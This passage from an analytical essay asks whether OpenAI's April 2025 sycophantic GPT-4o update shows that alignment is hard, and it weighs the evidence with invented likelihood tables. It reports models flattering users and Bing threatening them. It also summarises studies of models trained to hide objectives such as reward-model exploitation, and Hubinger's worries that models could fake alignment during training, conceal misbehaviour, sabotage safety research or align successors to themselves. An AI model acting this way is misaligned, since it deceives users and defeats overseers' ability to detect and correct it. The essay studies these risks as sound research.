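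John Pressman remarked that outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had taken every reasonable step or been foolish. In other words, they did not know which row to use. A full account of the company's checks would have helped them decide, but more screenshots of flattery would not have. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, made a similar complaint in early 2023, after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users and told one that it loved him. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, he guessed that the cause might be simple to fix, but found it disturbing that nobody outside could explain the behaviour. Outsiders have since learned a good deal about the April launch from OpenAI's second post and newspaper accounts, and most of it points to carelessness.

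### If carelessness is part of the difficulty

Pessimists can object that this calculation shouldn't exclude the effect of carelessness. As Mowshowitz argued, companies will always make mistakes, and competition makes mistakes more likely.

In *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, Michael Dickens (2026) argues at length that people could easily fail even at that level of difficulty. The title refers to a chart by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, that compares possible levels of alignment difficulty with problems such as building the steam engine and the Apollo programme. Dickens gives the example of Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, who built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769 without brakes, which no earlier steam device had needed, and is said to have driven it into a wall. Dickens also imagines a company that knows how to align a superintelligence but skips the work because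 it fears that a competitor will get there first.

Seth Herd, commenting on the essay, suggested that optimists often ask whether we could solve alignment, while pessimists ask whether we will. Some researchers give different answers to the two questions. Transformer reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell believes safe AI is possible but does not expect companies to build it without regulation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has written that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

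Treating technical difficulty and developer carelessness as separate possibilities brings institutions into the calculation and gives four cases. The table uses the same invented numbers and starts with a 50% chance that alignment is hard, whether or not the developer is careless.

| Case | Chance before the launch | Probability of the launch | Chance after the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard, developer is careless | 40% | 0.9 | 49% |
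| Alignment is hard, developer is careful | 10% | 0.5 | 7% |
| Alignment is easy, developer is careless | 40% | 0.8 | 43% |
| Alignment is easy, developer is careful | 10% | 0.1 | 1% |

The launch nearly rules out the comfortable case, in which alignment is easy and the developer is careful. "Difficult in practice" can cover the other three cases, in which alignment is hard, the developer is careless, or both. The probability of the launch is about 0.81 if alignment is difficult in practice and 0.1 if it is not, a ratio of about 8. That is substantial evidence on Jeffreys's scale, so pessimists are right that the incident supports them much more strongly when difficulty is defined this way.

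But most of that support is for carelessness. The incident raises the chance that the developer is careless from 80% to 92%, a likelihood ratio of 2.8, but raises the chance that alignment is technically hard only from 50% to 55%. A pessimist who counts carelessness to get the ratio of 8 cannot then cite that ratio as evidence that training methods will fail.

One launch is also weak evidence about the whole industry. In the table, carelessness is a fixed trait, but a company can learn from its mistakes, or be careless about a chatbot's tone and careful about a system that might escape its control. Competition could also make a company more careless as the stakes rise. The April launch is evidence about how OpenAI weighed ratings against its testers' doubts that month, and later launches are better evidence about whether the company changed.

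The two kinds of difficulty also need different remedies. Regulation or agreements between companies could help if developers know what to do and don't do it, but if they don't know, those measures can only give researchers more time.

### That people noticed within days

The quick discovery is hardly evidence about whether alignment is hard or easy, though optimists see it as a point in their favour. The update's flattery was so obvious, and so many people were using ChatGPT, that someone would probably have noticed it within days under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

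The discovery is a poor guide to how quickly people find faults in general, because a fault gets into the record only when someone finds it. Suppose two companies have each shipped five obvious faults, all of which users reported within a week, and one company has also shipped five subtle faults that nobody has found. Both companies would have the same record, with users catching every known fault within a week.

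*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) gives an idea of how much users leave unreported. Potts and Sudhof had Claude examine about 169,000 English conversations that people had with ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. Claude judged that ChatGPT had failed to do what the user wanted in 18% of them. In 78% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. In one common pattern, which they call the confidence trap, ChatGPT gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it.

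Part of this silence arose because the user wrote only one message in most of the conversations, and so had no later chance to complain. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of failures without an overt sign fell to 55%. The figure also describes single conversations, so if one user in five objects to a common fault, the developer will soon hear about it.

However, the study counts only the failures that Claude detected. Claude was much more capable than the GPT-4 models it was checking, and Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that developers do not have this advantage when they monitor their newest models.

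OpenAI has since looked for ways to find faults that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using a reasoning model to read real conversations and infer what went wrong from users' responses. This could catch a fault long before it causes an outcry. But it relies on users reacting, so it is weakest against flattery that they enjoy and believe.

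A better way to learn how often people miss faults is to plant some, because experimenters who know what they planted can count the misses as well as the successes. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes one such experiment, in which researchers trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models and to conceal that objective. Several teams found the objective, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the one team without access to the data failed.

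Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including sycophantic deference, that it would not admit to when asked directly. They had an automated investigator look for the behaviours with various tools. Its success varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the model. Behaviours learned from invented documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations.

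The experiments show that the chance of finding a fault depends on how it got into the model and what the investigators can see. Nobody can learn this from a fault that users could spot for themselves. However, these models were deliberately made secretive and HH was not, so the experiments do not show that ordinary faults are this hard to find.

### Persistent sycophancy and better scores

Some sycophancy was likely to persist whether or not alignment is hard, because OpenAI had restored a version that already flattered people. Persistence is a little more likely if alignment is hard, so it is slight evidence that alignment is hard.

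The better scores are only slight evidence that alignment is easy, because Yudkowsky and Soares, who think it is hard, also expected companies to reduce the problem eventually. In 2023, Karnofsky likewise expected Bing to behave less strangely over time, and warned that such improvements "might even provide false reassurance".

The table puts rough numbers on all four observations. Again they are invented, and readers can substitute their own.

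| Observation | Probability if alignment is hard | Probability if alignment is easy | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shipped the update | 0.82 | 0.66 | 1.24 |
| People noticed within days | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Some sycophancy persisted | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.13 |
| Later models scored better | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| All four together | 0.60 | 0.48 | 1.25 |

Together they would raise an estimate of the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to about 56%. An estimate of 10% would rise to 12%, and one of 90% would rise to 92%.

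Multiplying the ratios works only if each probability takes the earlier observations into account. For example, OpenAI's willingness to tolerate flattery helps explain both the launch and some of the persistence. Someone who already considered that willingness when judging the launch should be less surprised by the persistence and learn less from it.

For comparison, Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. That estimate covers more than whether alignment is hard, but the change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of between 8 and 19. Moving someone that far would take about 9 to 13 independent pieces of evidence, all pointing the same way, if each had a likelihood ratio of 1.25.

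### Whether the evidence carries over to superhuman systems

Even these modest ratios may be too generous, because using them assumes that the behaviour of a chatbot in 2025 depends at least a little on whether alignment will be hard for systems that surpass people. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, gave reasons to doubt that dependence in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025).

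Hubinger considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones. If developers only have to train away faults they can easily detect, he puts the problem at or below the steam-engine level of Olah's chart and expects them to succeed. HH's flattery was such a fault. But developers would also meet such faults along the way if the whole problem were as hard as the Apollo programme, so fixing one is weak evidence of how hard the whole problem is.

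He thinks the hard parts lie ahead. One is overseeing systems whose work is too complex for people to check, which Leike called the hard problem.

Another problem is making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it will also behave well where nobody can check. Developers have already met what Hubinger regards as the easy version of this problem. When models misbehaved, they usually did so openly or wrote down their bad reasoning where people could read it. He expects more capable models to hide their misbehavior better.

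Hubinger worries most about training models to pursue goals in the world over long periods, as an AI chief executive would. Such tasks reward gathering money and influence. They could also produce an agent with long-term goals of its own, which would then have a reason to act aligned during training to keep developers from changing those goals. At the beginning of 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe by this route at 20–25%, and in November 2025 he thought developers had barely begun such training.

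His estimates do change when the evidence bears on them. In early 2024 he also gave a 5–10% chance that simply training larger models to predict text would produce a catastrophically misaligned one. Developers then trained much larger models without this happening, and he lowered the figure to 1–5%. Using the middle of each range, the odds shifted in the optimists' favour by a factor of about 2.6, which is more than the whole April incident shifts them for either side in the example.

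#### The reply that the hard parts have been tested

Adrià Garriga-Alonso replied under the essay that researchers do have evidence about the hard parts. Pessimists had argued that a highly capable AI would pursue its goals ruthlessly. Existing models are capable and mostly behave more like people, so he thinks everyone should trust those arguments less, including about later systems.

He also thinks developers can approach superhuman systems in small steps, with each aligned model helping to align a slightly smarter successor. For most of its training the successor will be less capable than the model supervising it, so developers can instil good values early. As evidence that people can supervise stronger systems with AI help, he cited an experiment in which non-experts working with an AI assistant did better than either the non-experts or the assistant alone.

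Other commenters questioned how far the results of that experiment generalize. In one of its tasks, people had five minutes to answer questions about a story that would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. The assistant had access to the whole story, but people were better at understanding the passages it found, so each made up for a weakness in the other. That might not work with a system that is better than people at everything, the case Hubinger worries about.

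Hubinger agreed that working in small steps is the main hope and said it might well succeed. But he thinks the gap between one model and the next is growing. He also fears that a misaligned model could sabotage safety research and align its successor to itself, even if it isn't powerful enough to take over directly. Another commenter disputed that the gap is growing, because models have improved at a steady rate on some measures of ability. The answer depends on the measure, and neither showed which one best tracks how hard models are to supervise.

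Hubinger wrote that if Claude 3 Opus and an ordinary person could each work out what they would want after much more thought, he would probably prefer Claude's answer. Yudkowsky objected that Claude had come "not more than one millionth" of the way to matching a person in this respect. In his view, a model that plays a kind character well may have very different preferences from that character. If so, its good behaviour is weak evidence about what it would do if it were far more capable.

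Garriga-Alonso's strongest point is that a theory should lose credibility when its predictions fail, even if its main prediction is still untested. This applies more to how models have generally behaved since 2022 than to the April update, because no prominent theory predicted that chatbots would never flatter people or that a company could not restore an older version.

Hubinger was also describing the models of November 2025. If Boaz Barak was right in March 2026 that models had arguably passed the point where human supervision could reliably keep them safe, developers have begun to face the first of the hard parts. The behavior of those newer models is much better evidence about that part than anything GPT-4o did.

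Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI alignment researcher, argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that developers can learn from experiments and failures before the first "critical" try at alignment, though he accepted that they must get that try right. From the April 2025 GPT-4o update, they could learn that users reward flattery in their ratings and that a new reward signal can undo an old fix. Both lessons should be useful for later systems, but neither helps developers judge an answer they cannot understand.
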